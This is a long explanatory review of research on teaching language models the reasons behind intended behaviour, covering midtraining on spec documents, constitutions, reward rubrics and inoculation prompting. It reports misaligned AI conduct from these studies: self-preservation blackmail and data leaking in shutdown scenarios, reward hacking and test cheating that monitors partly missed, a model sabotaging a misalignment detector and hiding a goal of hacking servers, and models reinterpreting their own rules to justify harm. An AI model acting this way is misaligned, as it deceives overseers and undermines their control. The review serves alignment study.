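*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) resamples one decision of a language-model agent from the same model and runs the episode forward many times. In one example, a customer's message contains hidden instructions to issue a refund, and the agent obeys. The agent had already decided on the refund one step before the command that looks like the mistake.

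Resampling an early step makes the agent redo every later step too, so a harmless first step can look responsible for the outcome. Shah therefore blames the latest step where resampling still detectably changes the outcome. This method found the right step in an artificial case with a known cause, but Shah doesn't measure its accuracy on real failures. Shah reports that on a benchmark of real agent failures, the best language models identified the responsible step about 14% of the time when they only read the record of what the agent did.

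*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) tested a language model's hindsight feedback in a one-dimensional corridor with a key and a door, where the true advantage of each action was known. The feedback gave a good estimate of these advantages from about 10 episodes, whereas ordinary sampling needed about 1,000. In another small world, an agent still learned well when 30% of its feedback was wrong. But those errors were random, and a language model that regularly credits the most dramatic event would make systematic errors.

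### What a text record can establish

According to Zhang's survey, researchers can estimate an action's causal effect by restoring the exact situation before it, then running the episode with the original action and with an alternative. The average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect relative to that alternative if both runs use the same policy afterwards, the same scoring and the same rules for random events.

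A text record alone may not show whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with two worlds that produce identical records. Suppose an agent places orders through a server that is busy half the time, and every order succeeds. Whether the agent retries depends on whether the server is busy, but the record doesn't include the server's state.

| Server | What the agent did | Other choice in world A | Other choice in world B |
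|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | Retried and succeeded | Not retrying fails | Not retrying succeeds |
| Free | Didn't retry and succeeded | Retrying succeeds | Retrying duplicates the order and fails |
| Average effect of retrying | | +1/2 | −1/2 |

In both worlds, the record shows retries in half the episodes and success in all of them. A language model might explain convincingly that retrying saved the order, but the record could not show whether it did.

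Zhang ranks evidence in four tiers: tests from restored states, causal estimates from records under explicit assumptions, alternatives that a model generates, and mere predictions. By this standard, the weights that the language model assigns in Explanatory World Models are guesses until someone checks them against reruns. To check them, designers could save the state at some points in a sample of episodes, try other actions from there, and compare the measured effects with the weights.

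Restoring a state can be difficult. Feeding the same text back into a language model doesn't necessarily recreate its exact internal state, and it doesn't undo a payment or restore a web page that has since changed. Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical runs to measure how much they differ.

### Cause without purpose

Even a perfect test would show only which action produced the reward. In the warehouse, it would give the camera trick full credit.

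The same question applies to the simulated video service, where the full blocking rule lengthened sessions from about 8 recommendations to the limit of 30, while average reward per recommendation fell from 0.467 to 0.442. Whether that was an improvement depends on the service's purpose.

The explanations in *Beyond Temporal Proximity* don't depend on the reward function, which the paper presents as an advantage because designers can change the rewards and reuse the same explanations. An agent can learn from these explanations that wood led to a sword, but not why anyone wanted it to make one.

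## Teaching a language model the reasons for its intended behaviour

A language model can learn from a written explanation, so its developers don't have to attach a reason to every reward. They can write down once how they want the model to behave and why, then train it on that text. In the warehouse example, a sentence explaining that the owners want large boxes because they hold more goods would settle what to do with a large empty box, which the robot's rewards left unclear.

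Several developers publish a document of this kind, including OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Developers usually train a model to follow such a document by fine-tuning it on conversations where an assistant behaves as the document prescribes. Those conversations are consistent with more than one motive, like the choices between large red and small blue boxes.

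*Synthetic document fine-tuning* teaches the motive separately. Developers have a language model write thousands of articles, stories, forum threads or reports about the intended behaviour, then train the target model to predict that text, as in pretraining, without using any reward. Researchers call this *midtraining* when it happens between pretraining and the usual fine-tuning on conversations.

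### Two values from the same cheeses

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, describe the method in four steps:

1. Write a spec that gives both the intended behaviour and the reasons for it.
2. Generate a varied collection of documents that discuss the spec.
3. Train a pretrained model on those documents.
4. Fine-tune the model on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour.

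The first experiment used conversations in which an assistant states its cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordable things, because they favour American products, or just because they like the taste.

Li and colleagues wrote two specs, one explaining the same cheese preferences by affordability and the other by pro-American values. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small model, each on documents about one of the specs, then fine-tuned both on identical conversations about cheese. The copies then differed on topics that those conversations hadn't covered. The first preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

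Copies that read the documents but never saw the cheese conversations showed the values more weakly. The demonstrations therefore strengthened whichever value the documents had attached to them. Neither reason was truer than the other, as with Lampinen and colleagues' sentences about colour and texture. The model learns the reason that developers write down, even if their real reason is different.

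### Agents that learn they will be replaced

A more serious test concerned *agentic misalignment*, in which a model acting as an agent does something unethical to protect itself or its goals. In the test, the model runs a company's email. It reads messages indicating that the company may replace it, and it could prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential data. The fine-tuning data contained only short exchanges with no tools and no threat to the model, so the model could succeed only if the training generalised to a very different situation.

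For this test, Li and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation. It explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why a model that knows little about its situation shouldn't reason that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

They compared their method with the first stage of *deliberative alignment*, which OpenAI introduced in 2024. In that stage, developers put the relevant rules in the prompt and have a model reason about them before it answers. The developers keep the good examples, delete the rules from the prompts, and train on what is left, so the model has to recall the rules. OpenAI's full method then adds reinforcement learning with a judge that can read the rules. The baseline left this out, so the results don't show how well the full method would have done.

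| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor demonstrations | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning (deliberative alignment's first stage) | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The advantage is very large for the older model and modest for the newer one. Documents followed by demonstrations *without* written reasoning also beat the baseline on both models. The second result could help developers who monitor a model by reading its reasoning and would rather not train that reasoning directly.

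Li and colleagues then varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to reach the same result. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer when the demonstrations had no written reasoning and 10 times fewer when they did. These ratios don't count the tokens in the documents. At the highest volumes, Qwen3 trained only on demonstrations with reasoning caught up with the version also trained on the documents, because both were close to zero harmful actions. A harder test might have separated them, or the documents may help mainly when good demonstrations are scarce. Each data point comes from a single training run.

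### Explaining the rules or adding more of them

A developer lengthening a spec could explain the existing rules or add new ones for more situations. Li and colleagues compared these options using three specs that shared five core rules. The first contained only the rules. The second also explained the values behind each rule, and the third, which was as long as the second, instead divided each rule into many subrules. They used the same amount of training data for all three.

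Both longer specs reduced harmful actions. They differed most clearly on what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

The two longer specs were the same length, so the extra text alone can't explain the difference between them. This is the best evidence that the reasons themselves have some effect.

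A later experiment found no such benefit. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions with the same five rules, which included avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. One constitution gave no reasons. Another said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them. The third derived the other rules from loyalty to America. Its reason for avoiding harm, for example, was that America's lead in AI depends on other countries trusting American systems.

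The models learned these reasons. When the researchers asked them to explain a choice, the second model cited its constitution and the third cited American outcomes. But all three models behaved similarly on tests of misalignment, honesty and capability.

The experiment trained one model on each constitution, so it could have missed a small effect. Its reasons were also odd. National advantage is a strained reason for honesty, and a model could learn to repeat it without learning anything about what honesty requires in a new case. Li and colleagues instead explained what each rule was for. Neither experiment compared good and bad reasons for the same rule, which would directly test whether the quality of the reasons matters.

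### Demonstrations with and without ethical reasoning

Anthropic took up the subject after finding that its Claude 4 models, in fictional test scenarios, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. In unfamiliar situations, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. It misbehaved more when the test gave the AI a name other than Claude.

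Kutasov and colleagues first tried demonstrating the right behaviour. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of situations resembling the tests, kept only responses in which the assistant declined to do wrong, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the resulting transcripts. This barely helped. They then generated new responses with an added instruction, such as to think carefully about an AI's role, admit uncertainty and work openly within the rules, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant still declined every time, but now it also discussed the ethics of the situation.

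| Fine-tuning data | Size in tokens | Misaligned actions in three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Assistant declines to do wrong | About 30 million | 15% |
| Assistant declines and reasons about the ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Assistant advises users on their own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last dataset differs most from the tests because the user has the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks how far to raise the limit on automated defences. An earlier automatic response had cut power to 47,000 customers, but attackers now move faster than the staff who must approve each action. The assistant declines to choose a number, says who should decide, and suggests letting the system act alone only when its actions are easy to reverse.

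The advice data also gave the best result on a broader alignment assessment. Training on situations close to the test can hide a problem without fixing it. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such situations, and it almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

### Reasons or better answers?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in the training data matter more than the actions, but their comparisons don't fully separate the two. In one excerpt written with the added instruction, the assistant refuses to falsify records and plans to document the problem, object to the unfair criterion and go through the proper channels. In an excerpt written without it, the assistant mostly weighs its goals and then says it won't commit sabotage. Training on responses like the first gives a model examples of better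 conduct as well as more ethical reasoning.

The advice dataset has the same difficulty. Claude drafted and revised each user's question, then drafted an answer with instructions to follow the constitution. A fresh copy of Claude then read the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it more closely. Skipping the revision of the questions made almost no difference, but leaving out the final rewrite raised misaligned actions from about 1% to 19%.

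That rewrite could have improved the advice, the tone and the explanation all at once. The first drafts presumably contained some ethical reasoning too, since Claude wrote them under an instruction to follow the constitution, yet they hardly helped. So the result shows that the quality of the answers matters a great deal, but it doesn't show which aspect of quality made the difference.

A cleaner experiment would change only the reason given, keeping the conduct and the quality of the writing the same. Lampinen and colleagues came close to this with simulated agents by replacing explanations with random sentences or true but irrelevant ones. For language models, *Constitutional adapters* (2026) includes a partial control. Alongside documents based on Claude's constitution, the researchers generated documents from an invented handbook on careful work, which copies the constitution's structure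 and tone but has no ethical content. Comparing the two can show whether the constitution's content matters, but it can't separate the effect of the constitution's reasons from that of its rules, because the handbook leaves out both.

Fine-tuning teaches style. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (June 2026) describes an attempt to train Gemini 3 Flash to take a sensible amount of initiative. The training examples showed the assistant asking for clarification when a request was vague, and each example was reasonable on its own. The trained model asked for clarification about everything, including "What is 1+1?"

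A model's stylistic habits don't always explain its conduct, though. When a model did worse on a test of whether it would confirm a user's delusions, the same team suspected the many training conversations that opened by validating the user's feelings, and retrained without them. The share of replies with such openings fell from 26% to 20%, but the model confirmed delusions about as often as the version trained on the full set. Both versions confirmed them much less often than a model with no synthetic training.

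### Documents, stories and what a model merely knows

Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution. To keep the collection varied, Claude listed about a hundred types of document, divided these into several thousand subtypes, drafted documents of each subtype and then rewrote them. Some documents criticised the constitution. The most useful ones imitated ordinary web text or discussed the constitution openly, as a student might in a report on their country's constitution.

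Converting the same material into questions and answers taught the model the facts less well. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model learns facts from documents during pretraining and learns how to use those facts from conversations. Conversations full of unfamiliar claims may teach it that the assistant makes things up.

Fictional stories about AIs that behaved well also helped. In these, a narrator could describe how a character reached a decision. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none was specifically about blackmail. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced misaligned behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Training on a large collection of documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories matter, and think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

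A model that has learned about a constitution may still not act on it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models with better recall of the constitution also blackmailed less, which suggests that the models had done more than memorise it. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they themselves believed, and Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this gap.

Google DeepMind's team saw a clearer gap between knowledge and behaviour, since its early midtrained models could list the intended traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. In the finished experiments, fine-tuning on conversations improved results on all four alignment tests. Training on documents improved results on most of them and often added to the benefit of fine-tuning on conversations. The team had spent weeks getting no benefit from documents, often because the training damaged the model's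 other abilities. The spec that worked best explained how to balance the traits against each other and when not to follow them. The team suspects that these explanations helped but didn't test them separately.

### OpenAI's principles and its rewards for good conduct

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision explains existing principles more clearly and drops much of the detailed style advice. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news story citing Reuters,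 OpenAI said that its current models don't yet fully follow the new version and that it is exploring training methods to help them internalise the principles.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. This is the same problem as with the large red box. If every principle in the Spec leads to the same answer, the example can't show which principle should take priority when they conflict.

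OpenAI has also tested a more direct approach. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations that each called for one of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness or openness to correction. Each conversation came with a rubric. In one conversation, a user asks whether a medical trial the assistant cited earlier is real, and the rubric rewards the assistant for retracting the claim, avoiding invented references and summarising the evidence accurately.

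This model did better on 44 of 53 alignment evaluations than a model that had the same amount of ordinary training, with an average improvement of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and the model did significantly worse on three evaluations. When the added conversations were only about health, the model still improved on 17 evaluations outside health, including tests of deception and of reward hacking in code.

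Here the model was rewarded for its conduct, and the improvement still spread to unfamiliar subjects. Training can therefore generalize broadly without documents that explain the conduct. However, the rubrics were detailed and the conversations involved competing considerations, so they may have taught the model much of what an explanation would.

### A few contrary examples

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when later training conflicts with the documents. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained one model on documents describing AIs that followed a charter, a list of rules for allocating work that never mentions cost. They trained another on documents describing AIs that chose whatever was most profitable. They then trained both models on 8,192 examples in which the two motives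 led to the same choice.

When the motives later conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time, much as in the cheese experiment. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The first model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose profit only 46% of the time. In conversation, the first model endorsed the charter about as readily as before.

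This is less surprising given that the other 98% of the examples fit either motive equally well. Suppose the documents had made a learner 99.9% sure that it should follow the charter. Suppose also that someone who follows the charter breaks it to save money one time in ten, while someone who seeks profit does so every time. Each contrary example then multiplies the odds in favour of profit by ten. After three examples the two motives are about equally likely, and after six the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of profit. Neural networks don't calculate this way, but the arithmetic shows why 164 examples that all point the same way can outweigh millions of words, even if those examples are the developers' mistakes.

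Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents could teach a model rules that its fine-tuning examples didn't demonstrate. The examples required only five of the charter's seven clauses. On the other two, the documents raised the rate of correct choices from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The benefit shrank when the documents described those two clauses without showing anyone applying them. In a second invented setting, a fictional version of the Python programming language, models followed undemonstrated rules less as fine-tuning on the other rules continued.

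The effect also depended on the type of later training. With supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, one model that had read about the charter followed it 34 percentage points more often than a model that hadn't. With reinforcement learning on the same task and no written reasoning, the difference was 8 points, and both models mostly chose the more profitable option. When the model could reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter's wording and then picked the cheaper crew.

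These experiments used artificial rules and mostly one training run per condition, and Baines and colleagues expect that leading developers have better methods than the public ones they copied. Harmless later training seems to be less of a threat. *Model Spec Midtraining* came with two versions of Qwen3-32B, only one of which was trained on documents about its spec. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that this version lost much less of its intended behaviour than the other after further training on unrelated material. This result comes from a single training run.

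In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), Korbak, Raymond and colleagues at OpenAI tested a related kind of document on a model similar to o4-mini. They trained one model on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that chose the right action, and a second on documents about AIs that chose the wrong one. Both models then went through further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering. The first model gave better answers to multiple-choice questions close to the documents. When tested as agents, the two models were indistinguishable on average from each other and from a model trained on neither set.

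In conversation, both models did at least as well as the model trained without the documents. Korbak and colleagues suggest that reading about alignment may have made the subject more prominent to the models, however the fictional AIs behaved. The documents didn't explain the model's own spec, which the researchers list as something still to try, and the researchers deliberately left out safety training. The result is evidence that the effect of stories about well-behaved AIs can fade, but it is weaker evidence against explaining rules to a model and then training it on demonstrations of them.

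### Rewards that oppose the reasons

Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had been trained on the documents, and trained each further in environments that targeted harmless behaviour. Those three stayed ahead of the fourth. But the rewards encouraged behaviour the constitution also promotes, so the experiment shows only that the benefits last when the rewards agree with the constitution.

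Many training environments contain a flaw that rewards a model for cheating. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim or believe that their methods would make a model less likely to learn to reward hack in environments that encourage it. They say that developers also need a way to make the rewards consistent with the constitution.

Khursheed and colleagues tested such opposition directly. They rewarded the original gpt-oss-20b, and versions that had learned constitutions, for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 training steps, the original gave harmful answers to 82% of these requests, and the versions with constitutions to 60%. After 120 steps, the rates were about equal. Continuing to reward adherence to the constitution on other prompts held the rate to 65%. A version whose constitution had no rule against harm learned to give harmful answers about as slowly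 as the others with constitutions, so that rule didn't cause the slower learning.

The constitution changed how the models reasoned. The models with constitutions first argued that their rules didn't apply in 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. In one case, the argument was that a shiv was "just a small weapon". The version that had learned reasons for its rules argued this way as often as the version with bare rules. Li and colleagues had found that explanations make such reinterpretation rarer, but they measured it before any training had rewarded it.

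A second experiment rewarded models for passing coding tasks, which they could do by cheating. Models with constitutions learned to cheat on new coding tasks too, even when the researchers also rewarded them for following the constitution, which prohibited gaming evaluations. On written tasks unlike the training, they still cheated about half as often as the original model. On one of the two coding benchmarks, however, automated monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating than of the original model's, apparently because the models with constitutions cheated on tasks where cheating was harder to spot.

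## Telling the model how its reward is flawed

Developers who can't remove every flaw from a reward can still tell the model about those that remain. The rewarded behaviour may stay the same, but the model can learn something different from being rewarded for it.

Suppose a prompt tells a coding model not to cheat, the model cheats anyway, and the grader gives it full reward. Training strengthens whatever led to the cheating, which may include a willingness to ignore instructions. If the prompt had said that any way of passing the tests was acceptable in this exercise, a model that follows instructions would have cheated too.

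Suppose an obedient model cheats 1% of the time when told not to and 90% of the time when told it may, while a disobedient model cheats 90% of the time either way. The odds that a model is disobedient rise by a factor of 90 if it cheats despite the ban, but don't change if it cheats with permission. Several experiments suggest that training can have a similar effect, although it doesn't perform this calculation.

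### Cheating that spread

*Emergent misalignment* is broad misconduct that follows training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour. Researchers first described it in models that praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice after being fine-tuned to write insecure code. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that reward hacking can also cause it.

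The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an experiment in which researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat and then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. It cooperated with imagined bad actors and pretended to follow safety rules. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. In one sample of its private reasoning, it planned to hide its goal of hacking Anthropic's servers by telling the user that it wanted to help people.

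Further training on human preferences made the model behave well in conversation but not in programming. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that up to 70% of the misalignment remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

The Anthropic team then changed how the system prompt used in training, the instructions placed before a conversation, described hacking. When the prompt described hacking as acceptable, the model still learned to hack, but emergent misalignment fell by 75 to 90%. Prompts that strictly forbade hacking led to far more misalignment than permissive ones. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used permissive prompts in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

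### Inoculation prompting

The technique is called *inoculation prompting*. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. Two teams introduced it in October 2025, both using supervised fine-tuning.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 on the same answers to mathematics questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When they included an instruction about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with ordinary capitalization.

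Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) wanted the instructions to match what a flawed grader was rewarding. In *Inoculation Prompting*, they trained a small model entirely on programs that passed the visible test but didn't solve the problem. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often than before training, probably because it had still learned to follow instructions and write valid code.

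They also used restaurant reviews in which every review that mentioned ambience had a high rating. In the test reviews, the correlation was reversed. Telling the model during training to rate reviews that mention ambience higher recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious feature. Naming a different feature, such as food, worked much worse. This method needs no new data, but developers have to know which feature is spurious.

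Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt works by making the training answers less surprising. For a single choice in supervised fine-tuning, the push on the demonstrated option's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that option. If a model would answer in Spanish 5% of the time, the push is 0.95. If the prompt raises that to 95%, the push falls to 0.05, so training puts much less pressure on the model to speak Spanish in general.

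Other evidence fits this account. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training tended to inoculate better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in the four cases they report. Tan and colleagues taught a model that "Alice" answers in capitals and "Bob" answers in Spanish. A prompt that relied on one of these associations worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned it.

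The account also makes the reason given in the prompt less important. In a comment on the forum post *Inoculation prompting*, someone who worked on Wichers and colleagues' project says the original theory, that matching the instructions to the reward would keep the model obedient, was probably wrong. The commenter now thinks the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training doesn't need to strengthen a cheating persona.

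An experiment that tells the model nothing about its training supports that view. In *Inoculation Adapters Improve Upon Inoculation Prompting*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to produce the unwanted trait. They attach it while the model learns its task and remove it afterwards. This reduces the trait too. But when Africa and Holmes tested such an adapter, it also erased the trait they wanted to keep.

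### Describing the grader

Inoculation prompting asks for the bad behaviour. *Evaluation-conditioned training* instead describes the grader that will judge each answer, then describes a better grader when people use the model. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tested it on single-digit sums. A user proposes an answer, and the model has to reply that it is correct or incorrect. The grader's suggestibility, s, determines how much it rewards agreement, and the prompt displays it as a percentage:

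label = 100 × s / 1.5

Suppose the problem is 3 + 4.

| User's answer | Model's reply | Reward | If s = 0.6 (label 40%) | If s = 1.2 (label 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Correct | The larger of 1 and s | 1 | 1.2 |
| 7 | Incorrect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | Correct | s | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 8 | Incorrect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The model gets more reward for agreeing that 3 + 4 is 8 than for pointing out the mistake when the label is 80%, but less when the label is 40%.

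In training, s ranged evenly from 0.5 to 1.5, with an average of 1, so a model that can't see the label earns the same on average whether it accepts or rejects a wrong answer. If it can see the label, it earns the most by rejecting wrong answers when the label is below 67% and accepting them when it is above. Harris and colleagues then tested the model with a label of 0%, lower than any it had trained on.

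The other experiment used supervised fine-tuning on political writing. The training articles were strongly or moderately progressive or conservative, and each had a label giving its viewpoint. At test time, the label described an unbiased evaluator. In both experiments, one control group had no labels and another had labels assigned at random.

| Training | Wrong sums accepted, as a share of all replies | Accuracy on sums | Even-handedness on political questions |
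|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% | 82.0% |
| No labels | 47.9% | 51.5% | 49.8% |
| Random labels | 47.6% | 48.4% | 49.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% | 64.8% |

About half the users' sums were wrong, so a model that accepted every sum would score about 50% in the first column. The averages for correct labels combine six runs that learned to use the label with three that remained sycophantic.

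The arithmetic result also required less generalisation than it may seem. The reward already favoured the truth for every label between 33% and 67%, so the model had been trained to be honest with moderately strict graders before it encountered a perfectly strict one. Harris and colleagues also used a label of about 17% to choose which version of each model to keep. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if every grader in training rewarded agreement.

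On political questions, the untrained model scored highest, at 82.0%, when given the same unbiased instruction, though it also refused more often. Training on slanted articles lowered the score, and the labels recovered a little under half of the loss. The labels could help a developer who has to use such data, but a developer with a choice would do better to leave the articles out.

Harris and colleagues raise two objections to their own method. A description of a grader can be wrong, just as a reward can, though they think describing one's feedback accurately is easier than giving accurate feedback. A model may also work out how its real graders behave and ignore the description of an ideal grader it has never encountered. Another concern is that the method trains a model to fit its answers to whoever is judging them, which is close to reward-seeking.

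### Documents that changed what a model said

Prompts work only in training runs that the developer controls, and they can't hold a long explanation. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to inoculate a model in advance. They generated about 56,000 documents (roughly 200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws in their tests. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones, and then trained it with GRPO on 103 programming problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong so that cheating would be rewarded.

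The documents seemed to have worked, since the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended that view in debate, and described its own cheating more favourably than the original model did. But after learning to hack, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on an average of ten measures, where higher is worse, while five runs without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. An inoculation prompt kept misalignment about as low as in models that never learned to hack. It still helped after training on the documents, although one version of the prompt was unreliable in that case.

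Some of the difference was present before the model learned to hack. In one scenario, a model can use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect misalignment, and the documents alone raised its rate of misconduct from about 0 to about 0.9. Jose and Stastny aren't sure why. Without that scenario, the averages were:

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to hack |
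|---|---|---|
| No documents | 0.265 | 0.298 |
| Documents approving of hacking | 0.298 | 0.432 |

The documents therefore caused some harm themselves and also increased the harm caused by learning to hack. The second model reached only 0.334 when Jose and Stastny trained it on repaired problems, where it couldn't cheat.

They attribute the failure to the documents having to override an existing association rather than add a new one. The model had presumably learned from pretraining that AIs which cheat are bad in other ways too. To test this explanation, they wrote a second set of about 19,000 documents claiming that AIs which hack rewards also judge ethical questions by their consequences. The original model had no such association, and learning to hack made it reason this way only after it had been trained on the documents. The earlier experiment in which documents tied cheese preferences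 to a political value also added a new association.

Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents approving of hacking strengthened the link between hacking and misalignment, which they were meant to break. The sample they print opens with an AI that drove in circles to collect points in a boat-racing game. This is described as a warning before the text explains why such behaviour is useful. Thousands of texts like this mention hacking and misalignment together, even if they deny that the two are connected.

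The distinction isn't a complete explanation. The approving documents also added a link between hacking and helpfulness, but that link didn't control what the model learned later. The experiment used one model and one set of problems, and more or better documents might succeed. Still, the result does show that asking a model what it believes is a poor test of how it will respond to later training.

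O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, had more success with an invented token that had no prior meaning. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents in which AIs misbehave only when that token is present. They then included the token in the prompts while fine-tuning the model on dangerous advice, and removed it for testing. The rate of dangerous advice was 21%, compared with 49% for a model that had the same prompts but not the documents, and misconduct elsewhere fell from 41% to 17%. The method didn't work reliably on a smaller and a larger model from the same family, and an ordinary inoculation prompt did better overall.

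### Does the effect hold up elsewhere?

Outside researchers have had trouble reproducing Anthropic's results. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, used openly available models. The models usually learned to hack, but only sometimes went on to broad misconduct. The researchers also trained a seven-billion-parameter model with six different prompts about hacking, one run for each. Inoculation had no clear benefit, and the prompt that asked the model to hack led to the most misalignment on average.

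This is weak evidence against the technique. Misalignment was low on most of the tests, so a prompt had little to prevent, and Golechha and colleagues agree that the wide error bars make the result hard to interpret. Jose and Stastny did reproduce the benefit with a larger model and several runs per condition. The finding that strict warnings make matters worse has less support. Jose couldn't reproduce it with supervised fine-tuning in *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment generalization?* (2026).

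Another objection is that inoculation may only tie the behaviour to a context. If every training example begins with the same sentence, a model can learn to behave that way only after that sentence, regardless of its meaning. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) calls this conditionalization and reports that irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about Venus or an introduction to a perfume designer, sometimes suppressed traits too.

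They also replaced the single prompt with thousands of paraphrases, so that no fixed wording marked the training data. In teaching a model to answer in French but not playfully, they had found that a fixed prompt about playfulness suppressed both traits. Paraphrasing restored most of the French and only slightly increased the playfulness. But when the training data contained reward hacking, paraphrasing removed most of the protection against emergent misalignment. Each result comes from a single training run.

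Conditionalization can't be the whole explanation, because the meaning of the prompt often matters. Tan and colleagues found that a placebo closely resembling a working prompt gave no protection when it didn't mention the unwanted behaviour. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, strong inoculation prompts reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and prompts that drew out the trait did better than placebos. O'Brien and colleagues used 64 paraphrases in their ordinary inoculation prompts and still got a large benefit.

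### Misconduct that comes back

Even when inoculation succeeds on ordinary tests, the misconduct can return when a prompt resembles the training data. Dubiński and colleagues call this *conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model behaved much better without that prompt, but harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought back misaligned answers. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

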